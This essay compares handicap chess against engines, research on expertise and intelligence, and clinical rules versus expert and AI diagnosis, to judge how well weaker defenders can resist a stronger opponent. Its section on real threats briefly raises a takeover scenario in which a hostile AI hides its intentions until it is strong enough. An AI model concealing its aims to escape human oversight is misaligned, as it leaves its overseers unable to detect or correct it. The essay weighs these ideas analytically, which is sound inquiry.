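The method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 pawns, a rook 5, and a bishop or knight 3. A player with an extra queen therefore starts with 39 points against 30, or 30 per cent more. After both sides have traded off all their bishops and knights, the player has 27 points against 18, or 50 per cent more. Trading also leaves Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps.

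An extra rook should be worth almost as much as two extra bishops, but it starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game. Until then, titotal was effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms, and had generally lost most of the advantage by the time the rook could come into play.

Weak players also get less out of extra pieces. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to a player of roughly international master strength, one step below grandmaster. He puts it at perhaps 600 points for a player rated 1800 and only 50 or so for a typical eight-year-old, who will soon give a piece away. As a child, titotal often lost to their father despite starting with an extra queen.

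The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who had compared people fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles thought there was no point in discussing the details, because nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal answered that an amateur can win if given an extra queen. That is a fair reply to the general claim. But the handicap needed depends on how the stronger side plays, and Stockfish was playing in a way that doesn't suit handicap games.

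### Playing for mistakes

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine with special versions for handicap games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), Leela without a queen performed at a rating of between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit. Stockfish without a queen scored only 10% against someone rated 1100, which amounts to a performance rating of about 700. These ratings aren't directly comparable, because online ratings can be several hundred points higher than official ones, but that explains only part of the gap.

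Stockfish looks for the move that works best against the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move probably loses to the best reply, so it picks the one that leaves it least far behind, even if this makes the game simple for a human opponent. Searching further ahead doesn't fix the problem and can make it worse. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, had Leela play without a queen against a fixed opponent, using either its ordinary search or a new one:

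| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search (per cent) | Wins with the new search (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 37 |
| 800 | 35 | 58 |
| 20,000 | 25 | 82 |

The ordinary search assumes that the opponent can see as far ahead as Leela. When it searches 20,000 positions, it finds clever replies that the real opponent would miss, so Leela avoids moves that would have worked. Joshi's version keeps looking further ahead for Leela's own moves, but after a set number of visits to a position, it stops improving its estimate of what the opponent will play there.

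Suppose Leela is evaluating a trap with three possible replies, only one of which escapes. After a brief search, it has made 70 visits to one losing reply, 20 to the other and 10 to the escape. An ordinary search would continue until it found that the escape works, then shift nearly all its visits there and reject the trap. Joshi's search freezes the split at 70, 20 and 10, so it continues to rate the trap as 90 per cent likely to work. This change gained Leela's handicap bots about 150 Elo points against people online.

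Training specifically for handicap games also made a difference. Leela's regular networks sometimes played as if their missing bishops were still on the board. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers trained new networks on games in which Leela started without a knight, against an engine that imitated strong human players. With this training, Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The conventional engine Komodo Dragon had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten against grandmasters with the same handicap.

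The resulting style is the opposite of titotal's. Leela avoids trades, even if that means retreating a piece to a worse square. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, explains that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. Leela also steers the game towards unusual pawn arrangements that people have little experience of.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares the strategy to rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but also gains no advantage over an opponent who always plays rock. Playing paper every time beats that opponent but loses to anyone who notices and switches to scissors. Leela's odd moves carry a similar risk, since an equally strong engine could probably punish some of them. But Kaufman says that when giving a handicap, the handicap bots still do better than normal engines against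 programs trained on human games, and probably also against traditional engines, though by a smaller margin.

Sometimes a player can play for mistakes without weakening its own position. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that already plays this old board game perfectly. When several moves all keep the draw, the program picks the one most likely to cause its opponent trouble. So even in a solved game, a player with a better model of an opponent who makes mistakes can win more often.

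### Grandmasters with an extra piece

In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara beat the first version of Leela's knight-handicap bot 7–3. About a year later, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, played an improved version, with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move. He won the first game, drew two and lost 13, for a score of 2–14. In the forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), Kaufman calls this much better than other top players' results. Members of the world's top 50 had scored 4 per cent in 80 earlier games against the same version and won none.

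Nakamura then played Leela when it started without a rook, and lost 4.5–9.5. He had expected the larger handicap to help more. Kaufman thinks people misjudge these handicaps because the usual piece values apply to the endgame. At the start of a game, he puts a missing knight at about 3 pawns, a missing rook at about 4 and a missing queen at about 8. These values fit the difficulty titotal had in using the extra rook.

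In March 2026, Leela played without its queen against opponents who played without a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes how Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game series. After 300 games, mostly at three minutes a side, Leela had scored over 86 per cent against strong players, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games on these easier terms. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose official fast-chess rating is over 2700, finished with a winning score. He scored 20–14 after a losing first day, and the next best player scored 25–32.

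People often failed to win endgames in which they were still about a piece ahead. Some games ended with a simple tactic, but in others Leela recovered through a series of small human errors, according to *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026). When people won, they needed more than 70 moves on average. Small differences in accuracy matter over a game that long, as they do with one-miss threats. If errors are independent, a player who avoids serious errors on 99 per cent of moves has about a 50 per cent chance of playing 70 moves without one. The chance rises to 93 per cent for a player who avoids them on 99.9 per cent of moves.

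### What more thinking time buys

The best evidence from slow games comes from Jerusalem, where 19 strong players faced Leela in 31 games in November 2025. Leela started each game without a rook. The players had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds a move, and there was prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, so that score gave it a performance rating of about 2321. Leela played at blitz speed, using a few minutes per game, on a home computer that ran up to 12 of the games at once.

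The chess website Lichess scores players' accuracy by comparing their moves with an engine's. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92. The 97 per cent figure is partly circular, because a move reduces the score only if it reduces the player's chance of winning, and someone who starts a rook ahead and stays ahead rarely makes such a move. The losers' scores are better evidence, because they show that a player could start with an extra rook, make mostly good moves and still lose.

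The decisive tactics rarely exploited obvious blunders, but masters can usually spot such tactics given enough time. So these players generally understood the danger, and they recognised it more accurately when they had more time.

Kaufman estimates the rating at which a person should score half the points against Leela. In slow chess, he puts it at about 2400 when Leela plays without a rook and 2600 when it plays without a knight. With 45 minutes each instead of 90, the person would need a rating about 100 points higher. The knight figure rests mainly on earlier experience and belief, since the Jerusalem event included only two games at that handicap.

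Leela without a rook had performed at a rating of about 2909 in fast games against members of the world's top 50. That is almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem, even though Leela played at a similar speed in both. A player rated 600 points below an opponent has an expected score of only 3 per cent, so giving the human an extra two hours or so can turn near-certain defeat into an even contest.

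In a 60-move game, three minutes plus two seconds a move comes to five minutes in all. The Jerusalem players would have had two hours, or 24 times as long. By a rough calculation, each doubling of the time would be worth nearly 130 points if time explained the whole difference. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* includes a separate estimate by Kaufman that tripling the time is worth about 200 points, which also comes to nearly 130 per doubling.

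The close match is partly luck, because the two groups of players were very different. Many of those in Jerusalem were teenagers or young adults, who often play better than their ratings suggest, which would make Leela look weaker in slow games than it was. Against only the titled players there, Leela performed at 2417, which reduces the difference to about 490 points. The comparison also gives extra time only to people, and Leela might keep some of its lead if it could use extra time too.

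### What carries over to real threats

A stronger chess player wins through the opponent's mistakes, so a weaker player can defend by trading pieces or blocking the position, which leaves fewer mistakes to make. In the thread that Kaufman started, an amateur describes 14 games against Leela, which played without a rook. He locked the pawns together and moved his king back and forth between two squares for dozens of moves. He drew five games and won none, while a player of Nakamura's strength drew five and won two.

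The amateur's five draws are a poor result in chess, but they might be a good one for a defender, who may only need to avoid losing, as a guard only needs to keep a burglar out. But if a single loss is a disaster, the amateur's nine losses matter much more than the draws.

Handicap chess also shows why it matters which opponent a defence is tested against. An extra queen looks like an overwhelming advantage to somebody who has played only Stockfish, but much less so to somebody who has played Leela. A defence that holds against an opponent that assumes perfect replies may fail against one that looks for moves people answer badly. Conversely, a commenter under titotal's post points out that computer opponents in strategy games often get far more resources than the human player and still lose, presumably because people learn their habits.

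Some features of chess make defending easier than it would be against most real threats. Both players can see the whole board, so nobody has to work out whether an attack has begun or how many pieces the attacker has. titotal accepts that secret information, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict, but notes that the other side might have an advantage in resources far greater than a queen. Another commenter objects that a hostile AI would be unlikely to reveal itself while it was weak. The handicap would then be worth little, because the defender wouldn't know when to use it.

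The moves are fixed as well. Pieces can't change sides or gain new moves, and a losing player can't change the rules. In one game of the 32nd correspondence final, Edwards spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance a pawn to the square he wanted. He then realised that the next stage would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules don't allow, and the game ended in a draw. A real attacker wouldn't have to stop at such a limit. A proof that checkers is a draw holds only for the moves in the rule book, and a security system that is perfect against every known method of entry may still fail against a new one.

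Chess players also get rematches. Xiong could lose on his first day and still win the prize, and titotal needed about 50 games to find a way to win with an extra rook. That kind of practice helps a defender only if the early losses do little damage.

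## People who have learned the task: does intelligence still separate them?

In 1908 the psychologist Edward Thorndike asked whether practising a task makes people more alike or less alike in how well they do it. Chess players can remain very far apart in skill even after practice, but most people who deal with known dangers do more routine work. If practice makes people nearly equal at such work, a trained guard of ordinary intelligence should do about as well as a brilliant one.

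Early researchers got conflicting answers, partly because they measured performance in different ways. Suppose one person takes 20 seconds per item and another takes 10, and practice makes both twice as fast. The gap in time shrinks from 10 seconds to 5. But the slower person now finishes 6 items a minute instead of 3, and the faster one 12 instead of 6, so the gap in output has doubled. Ackerman (1989), in *Individual Differences in Learning and Cognitive Abilities*, reports converting older results to time per item. Across 24 short experiments, the standard deviation between people fell with practice by an average of 34 per cent.

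### Tasks that become automatic

Phillip Ackerman, a psychologist who studies how people acquire skills, thinks the answer depends mainly on whether the task is consistent. In a consistent task, the same signal always calls for the same response, as when a typist presses the same key for every *a*. An inconsistent task keeps presenting new combinations, so people have no fixed response to memorise.

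People learn a consistent task in three phases, and Ackerman links each phase to a different ability. At first they have to work out what to do, so general intelligence matters most. They then strengthen the links between signals and responses, and perceptual speed, which is quickness at simple jobs such as finding every *a* on a page, becomes the best predictor of performance. Finally the responses become automatic, and the remaining differences come mostly from how fast people can move. With an inconsistent task, people never get far beyond the first phase, so intelligence continues to matter.

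Ackerman tested this on 86 students with a simplified air-traffic game. A plane joined the queue every seven seconds. Players used four keys to bring planes down through three holding levels and land them before they ran out of fuel. A plane's type and the weather determined which runways it could use. A 747 could never use a short runway, for example, but a propeller plane always could. The rules stayed the same as the weather changed. The students played 24 ten-minute rounds over three days and also took tests of reasoning and perceptual speed.

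The students' average time per landing fell from 22.2 seconds to 9.9, and the standard deviation fell from 8.8 seconds to 1.35. The standard deviation went from 40 per cent of the average to 14 per cent, so the students became more alike even relative to their average time. The correlation between general intelligence and performance was highest in the early rounds and declined with practice, while the correlation with perceptual speed rose and then levelled off. None of these correlations was much above 0.5, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between people.

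The same students practised seven simpler tasks, with less clear results. When they had to press the correct one of nine keys, the standard deviation of their times fell from 158 to 101 milliseconds. When they looked for matching numbers in a list that never repeated, they got faster on average, but the standard deviation rose from 618 to 670 milliseconds. Both results fit the theory. But neither the average nor the standard deviation improved when they swapped letters for numbers using a fixed code, although that is also a consistent task, and Ackerman had no obvious explanation for this.

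More intelligent players did better throughout practice in a more realistic air-traffic simulation. According to Hambrick's (1998) summary, *Ackerman (1992)*, players had to guide arriving and departing planes as well as planes passing through. The correlation between general ability and overall performance stayed about the same with practice, and the correlations with reasoning and spatial ability rose. The correlation with ability fell as expected only for requests for information, a simple and consistent part of the job. Ackerman had expected it to fall for other consistent parts too, so consistency doesn't fully explain the decline.

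Other abilities may matter even when general intelligence matters less. Ackerman (1999) reports in *Psychomotor and Perceptual Speed Abilities and Skilled Performance* that two tests of perceptual speed improved predictions of air traffic controllers' performance both in the laboratory and at work. Real controllers train for nearly three years before they are fully proficient.

Skills that require thought also seem to fade faster than manual ones. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of pilots who had learned to fly by hand but then relied on autopilot for most of their careers. Their manual control was rusty but largely intact. They did much worse at keeping track of where the plane was and recognising failed instruments.

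Responding to an alarm is a consistent task when the alarm has one meaning and one correct response, so drills should help the least able member of a crew respond almost as well as the most able. Fraud investigation is less consistent because cases combine familiar tricks in new ways. A written rule can sometimes make such a job more consistent.

### Can knowledge make up for lower ability?

Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who studied experts, thought that they could get round the limits of their general abilities even in demanding fields. He mainly meant the limits of working memory, which holds only a few items at once.

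*Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes one of Ericsson's early experiments, in which a student trained for over 200 hours and went from remembering 7 random digits to remembering 79. The student was a keen runner and memorised many groups of digits as race times. He was no better than before at remembering letters. His working memory hadn't grown, but he had learned to use long-term memory in its place. Ericsson thought that chess masters and other experts do something similar.

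Ericsson also argued that differences in practice largely explain differences in expert performance. David Hambrick and his colleagues, his most persistent critics, combined 88 studies of deliberate practice, defined as structured activity designed to improve performance. Such practice accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in performance in games, 23 per cent in music and 20 per cent in sports, but only 5 per cent in education and 1 per cent in the professions. In a study of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, those who became masters reported taking between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice to reach that level.

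Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies because they didn't meet his criteria for deliberate practice. That was awkward, because he had used several of them as evidence for his own view, and some were his own work. But even if Hambrick and colleagues are right about practice, intelligence may not explain the rest of the variation. Some of it is measurement error, and some may come from better teaching or an earlier start.

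To test whether knowledge gets round the limits of ability, researchers have to look for an interaction between the two. A simple model is

performance = *b* × ability + *c* × knowledge + *d* × ability × knowledge

where ability and knowledge are in standard deviations from the average. One more unit of ability then adds *b* + *d* × knowledge to performance. If *d* is zero, ability helps experts and novices equally. Ericsson's claim requires *d* to be negative. For example, if *b* is 10 and *d* is −4, an extra unit of ability is worth 14 points to someone whose knowledge is one standard deviation below average, but only 2 points to someone two standard deviations above.

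### Looking for the interaction

In 2010 Elizabeth Meinz and Hambrick tested 57 pianists on sight-reading, playing unfamiliar music straight from the page. Practice mattered most, but working memory also helped, and they found no sign that the benefit was smaller for the most practised pianists. Hambrick and Randall Engle had earlier asked 181 adults to listen to made-up radio broadcasts of baseball games and answer questions about them. People who knew baseball remembered far more, but a larger working memory also helped, even among those who knew the game best.

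A sample of 57 is too small to rule out a modest interaction, and other researchers have found one. Glavaš, Pandžić and Domijan (2023) mention two examples in *The role of working memory capacity in soccer tactical decision making*. In one, geologists had to infer the structure of an area's bedrock, and spatial ability helped only those who knew less geology. In the other, working memory mattered less to the situational awareness of more skilled pilots. Hambrick has suggested that experts can work around their limits when the information stays the same, as on a geological map, but not when it keeps changing.

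Glavaš and colleagues tested 129 professional, amateur and recreational footballers. The players watched short clips of real matches and chose between two options for the player with the ball. Professionals were faster and more accurate than the others. Players with larger working memories were also faster, at every level of expertise. The data favoured a model in which the effect of working memory did not depend on expertise, by about 12 to 1 for speed and 10 to 1 for accuracy.

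But working memory made no detectable difference to accuracy unless a distracting voice played in the background. The quicker decision might be worth very little to a guard who has time to look properly.

Studies of job performance have much larger samples. Frank Schmidt and colleagues (1988) studied 1,474 people in four military jobs and found that the gap between more and less able workers stayed about the same during their first five years. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2024) analysed data on 10,088 people in 31 American military occupations and found almost no interaction between ability and experience. This is good evidence that a few years of ordinary experience don't remove the advantage of ability. It is much weaker evidence about the experts Ericsson had in mind, who have often practised intensively for a decade or more.

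The largest of these studies does find some compensation, though in children. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, used tests that 17,979 American children took up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. The tests covered mathematics, reading, science, working memory and the ability to switch between rules. Ericsson's claim requires a negative interaction. Of 34 estimates, 23 were negative, six were positive and five were indistinguishable from zero.

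The effects were fairly small. In fifth-grade mathematics, an extra standard deviation of general ability added about 0.96 standard deviations to the test score of a child whose specific skill in mathematics was one standard deviation below average, and about 0.73 to the score of a child one standard deviation above. The benefit of general ability was therefore about a quarter smaller for the more skilled child. In first grade the pattern was reversed, and general ability helped the more skilled children more.

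Bardach and colleagues also used "skill" in an unusual sense. After taking out general ability, they inferred each skill from what a child's repeated scores on one test still had in common. They didn't measure the children's knowledge separately. Hambrick's baseball study comes closer to what Ericsson meant, because it tested people's knowledge of the game directly.

### Differences within the top one per cent

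Some people think that ability matters up to a threshold, often put at an IQ of about 120, but makes little difference above it. Malcolm Gladwell popularised this threshold hypothesis in *Outliers*, which also made Ericsson's 10,000 hours of practice famous.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth provides the best-known evidence that differences in intelligence still matter among very able people. Since the 1970s, its researchers have followed American adolescents who scored in the top one per cent for their age. Ordinary school tests are too easy to distinguish between such children, so by the age of 13 the participants took the SAT, a university admissions test for people about four years older. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) tracked 2,409 of them for more than 25 years and found that those with higher SAT scores were more likely to have creative achievements such as patents and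 books.

Education might explain this, because abler children tend to get higher degrees. In 2008 the same researchers tested this by comparing people with the same level of degree, using the mathematics scores of 1,586 participants. Among people with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates alike, those who had scored higher by age 13 were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication.

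These results are hard to reconcile with a threshold at 120, or even at the top one per cent. A high score at 13 may bring encouragement and faster teaching, which could account for part of the difference. More importantly, people earn patents and publish scientific papers by finding something new. Someone who is better at that may be no better at recognising a danger that a textbook already describes.

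### Selection and much larger gaps

All these correlations depend on who is in the sample. Suppose ability correlates with performance at 0.5 across the whole population, and each extra unit of ability improves performance by the same amount at every level. Among the top one per cent in ability, the correlation would be only about 0.18, because these people would differ much less in ability and other causes would account for more of the variation in their performance. A weak correlation in a group selected for ability is therefore poor evidence that ability has stopped helping.

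Choosing people by their performance can be even more misleading. Suppose that performance is ability plus practice, which are unrelated and vary equally. Each then correlates with performance at 0.71. Among the best tenth of performers, each correlates with performance at only 0.38, and they correlate with each other at −0.71, because people who reached the top with less ability had to practise more. A researcher who studied only this group could easily conclude that practice had made ability unimportant.

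Restricted range also makes practice look less important than it is. Hambrick and his colleagues found that practice explained only 1 per cent of the variation in performance among elite athletes, and they acknowledge that restricted range lowers this figure. They also point out, fairly, that Ericsson himself had said practice was closely related to performance even among the elite.

Statistical corrections can undo some of this, but they can't supply data on abilities that no person has. A person with one-in-ten-thousand ability is about 3.7 standard deviations above average. If a machine's advantage were several times larger than that, the benefit might keep growing at the same rate, level off or accelerate, and we couldn't learn which from studies of people. A machine might also lack the limits that make trained people perform alike, such as finger speed.

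Sometimes the task limits how well anyone can do. Planes joined the queue in Ackerman's game every seven seconds, so even a perfect player could land only about 86 in a ten-minute round, plus any that were waiting at the start. After four hours of practice, his students were landing about 61 on average, so even the most intelligent player could beat the average student by only about 40 per cent. The students' scores had become much more alike but were still well below the maximum. In most real jobs nobody can calculate the maximum, so similar results among trained people don't show how much better a far more capable reasoner could do.

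## Medical danger signs: when a simple rule does as well as an expert

Medicine has many written rules for telling when a common complaint might be something serious. Someone had to understand the problem well to write them, but applying them takes little training, so they are a good test of how much an expert's judgement adds once that understanding is written down.

### The Ottawa ankle rule

Most twisted ankles are only sprains. Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani (2006), in *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran*, report that about 15 per cent of patients have a significant fracture, yet hospitals X-ray almost all of them. In the early 1990s Ian Stiell and his colleagues in Ottawa looked for a way to tell which patients didn't need an X-ray. Doctors examined 750 adults with ankle injuries and recorded the same 32 findings for each. The researchers dropped findings that doctors couldn't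 agree on or that had little to do with fractures, then looked for a short combination of the rest that identified every significant fracture. They tested this rule on new patients and simplified it, removing an early criterion that sent everyone aged 55 or over for an X-ray.

The rule applies to people with pain around the ankle bones. They need an X-ray if they have at least one of these signs:

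- tenderness at the back edge or tip of the inner ankle bone
- tenderness at the back edge or tip of the outer ankle bone
- inability to put weight on the foot straight after the injury and for four steps in the emergency department.

Suppose a 30-year-old woman lands badly while playing basketball and comes in with a swollen ankle. A nurse presses the inner and outer ankle bones, and neither hurts, although the soft tissue in front of the outer bone is very sore. The woman limped off the court and can still limp four steps, which counts as walking. She has none of the signs, so she goes home without an X-ray. Tenderness at the tip of the outer bone would have been enough on its own to order one.

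A rule's sensitivity is the share of people with a fracture whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without one whom it clears. Yazdani and colleagues applied the ankle rule, along with a companion rule for the middle of the foot, to 200 patients, 37 of whom had fractures. The rules flagged all 37, for a sensitivity of 100 per cent, and cleared 66 of the other 163, for a specificity of 40.5 per cent. Doctors who followed them would have ordered 134 X-rays instead of 200. The perfect sensitivity may be partly luck, because a rule that catches 92 per cent of fractures would still catch all 37 about one time in 20.

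Gomes, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures*, combined 15 studies covering 8,560 adults in total and got less impressive figures, with a sensitivity of 91 per cent and a specificity of 25 per cent. But three of the studies accounted for 116 of the 130 missed fractures, and in the other twelve the rule caught nearly 99 per cent of fractures. If 15 per cent of people like the basketball player have a fracture, her risk if she tests negative under the rule is about 6 per cent on the combined figures, but about 1 per cent on those from the other twelve studies.

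The low specificity is deliberate, since an unnecessary X-ray does much less harm than a missed fracture. Ordering an X-ray when any one of several signs is present makes misses rarer and false alarms more common. In *Ottawa Ankle Rules*, a study of 144 injured children and adolescents, the best single sign, being unable to walk four steps, missed 17 per cent of fractures. Tenderness of the outer bone missed 28 per cent, and the complete set of signs missed none.

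Gomes and colleagues cite an earlier review that found the rule equally accurate whatever the profession of the person who examined the ankle. So accuracy seems to level off once someone knows where to press. Another review they cite found no significant change in what doctors did, perhaps because X-rays were close at hand and doctors feared being sued.

### Formulas against clinicians

The ankle rule is a recent example in an old argument. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether trained clinicians or statistical formulas were better at predicting what people would do. Clinicians thought they had the advantage because they could consider each patient as an individual. Meehl separated collecting information from combining it. A person may have to notice that a patient is anxious, or press an ankle, but a formula can still combine the information. He reviewed 20 studies on subjects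 such as academic performance and parole violations. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, he found that the formulas consistently outperformed skilled people. Many clinical psychologists reacted to his work with hostility.

Much larger reviews have since supported him, though the advantage is modest. *Interest of a Joint Use of Two Diagnostic Tools of Burnout* describes one from 2000, in which William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from psychology and medicine. They compared clinical judgement with "mechanical" prediction, meaning any fixed procedure that needs no expert interpretation. Mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, while clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The two were about equal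 in the rest.

In diagnosis, simple rules and doctors usually do about equally well. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 46 comparisons between rules and doctors' judgement, covering 13 conditions. In 36 of them, rules and doctors missed a similar share of cases. The rules missed fewer in only two, and in both they also produced more false alarms. A rule that only matches doctors is still useful, because less experienced staff can use it too.

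### Why a formula does so well

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a formula can predict better than human judges without having the right weights. In one of his examples, judges' predictions of graduate students' grades at the University of Illinois had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Adding up the same information with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60.

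Suppose a prediction depends on two unrelated signals measured on the same scale, and the best formula gives one twice the weight of the other. A formula that weights them equally will produce scores that correlate at 0.95 with the best formula's. Nearly all the benefit comes from choosing the right signals and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the risk, which an expert has to do only once.

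A formula is also consistent, while a doctor may judge the same case differently on Monday and Friday. Suppose a doctor rates a set of cases twice, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.64. If the inconsistency is random, it multiplies the ratings' correlation with the true outcome by the square root of 0.64, or 0.8. If a perfectly consistent version of the same doctor would reach a correlation of 0.50, the real doctor would reach only 0.40, even without misunderstanding any of the signals.

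Researchers can test this by building a formula that imitates a judge and comparing their accuracy. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* collects such experiments. In one, nine nuclear medicine physicians estimated the chance of coronary artery disease from five facts about each patient, and formulas that imitated them improved on their accuracy by 0.07. In another, ten clinicians estimated IQ from inkblot tests, and the formulas did worse than the clinicians. A formula's consistency is of little use if it leaves out something the judge noticed.

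Sometimes the outcome is so uncertain that neither experts nor algorithms can predict it well. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* compared therapists with an algorithm at predicting which patients would stop injuring themselves. The algorithm was right 67 per cent of the time and the therapists 63 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Predicting that everyone would stop would have been right 49 per cent of the time. Therapists showed no sign of improving as they treated more patients, so this kind of practice doesn't seem to help much.

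### Difficult diagnoses

Doctors use the ankle rule to answer one yes-or-no question. When a patient has symptoms that fit dozens of conditions, a doctor also has to think of the right one and choose tests that distinguish it from the others. Machines have recently done much better than individual doctors at this.

Microsoft published one of the largest comparisons of AI and doctors in October 2026, in the journal *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one controls costs and one checks for errors. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1 per cent for generalist doctors. On 325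 emergency department records, the system scored 80.3 per cent and the doctors scored 46.8 per cent.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. Each case began with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or machine could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file revealed only what it was asked for, and made up plausible results for tests the original doctors had never ordered. Another model graded the final diagnosis.

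The 21 doctors in that version had a median of 12 years' experience. They averaged 19.9 per cent, and the best scored 41 per cent. They were not allowed to look anything up, because the published cases are online. They had no time limit but spent about 12 minutes on each case. In the 2026 paper, doctors scored 22 per cent without references and 36 per cent with textbooks and online sources, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Nobody tested specialist teams, although in practice doctors would send many such patients to a specialist.

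The cases also favoured a reasoner who suspects rare diseases. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the patients in these difficult journal cases was healthy, so they couldn't measure false alarms. If a disease affects one in 10,000 patients and a system wrongly suspects it in 2 per cent of the others, the system would raise about 200 false alarms for each real case.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), also published in *Science*, used the written records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced doctors listed possible diagnoses for each patient, and two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often the model's and each doctor's lists included the right diagnosis or something very close.

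| Stage | o1 (per cent) | First doctor (per cent) | Second doctor (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Seen by emergency doctor | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

The model's lead was largest when patients arrived, when there was least information. By admission, its lead over the first doctor had mostly disappeared. The added information also made more difference than the gap in ability, since both doctors did better at admission than the model did on arrival. But the doctors in this comparison couldn't see or hear the patient, as they usually would. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro points out that the task was to give a second opinion, without making real-time decisions or managing patients.

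The lead is usually smaller on ordinary cases. *Performance evaluation of large language models* covers 154 emergency patients at a hospital in Zhejiang, China, in 2025. Three models got the main diagnosis right in 86 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with 77.5 per cent for junior doctors. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, specialists scored 92 per cent and three versions of ChatGPT scored 97 to 99 per cent. When doctors are already right nine times in ten, there is little room to improve, but a lead of five to seven points still means many more correct diagnoses over thousands of patients.

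Brodeur and colleagues also tested recognition of known dangers more directly. In 18 teaching cases, they counted how many of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the ones too dangerous to overlook, appeared on each list of possible diagnoses. The median for o1-preview, an early version of o1, was 92 per cent, which was not significantly better than senior doctors, trainees or the older model GPT-4. With only 18 cases, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the same model clearly did better than doctors elsewhere in the study, including on how well it explained its reasoning in teaching cases from the same course. Doctors learn these dangers early and rehearse them often, which may be why the model had so little advantage.

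### Reasoning or breadth of knowledge?

Nori and colleagues attribute language models' advantage over doctors mostly to breadth of knowledge. Medicine is too large for one person to master, so doctors become either generalists or specialists, while a language model has much of the knowledge of both. On this view, comparing it with a single generalist is like comparing a hospital with one of its doctors. GPT-4o's results support this explanation, because it answers without a long stage of reasoning, yet it scored 49 per cent on the journal cases, better than the best doctor in the earlier test.

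But reasoning clearly mattered too. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 79 per cent on the same cases. The two models may also differ in knowledge, so a better comparison is the same model with and without the panel of five imaginary doctors. The panel raised scores by 11 percentage points on average, though it gave the models no new medical facts.

DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes an example from the *Science* paper. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems and never found the cause. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to a past stomach operation and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. The difficulty was in thinking of scurvy, since most doctors know about it and GPT-5 certainly had the information.

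That may also be why reference books helped the doctors so little, since people can't look up a disease that hasn't occurred to them. Doctors don't necessarily benefit from access to a capable model either. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on six diagnostic cases in which GPT-4 had a median score of 92 per cent. Doctors who could consult it scored 76, hardly more than the 74 of doctors with conventional resources.

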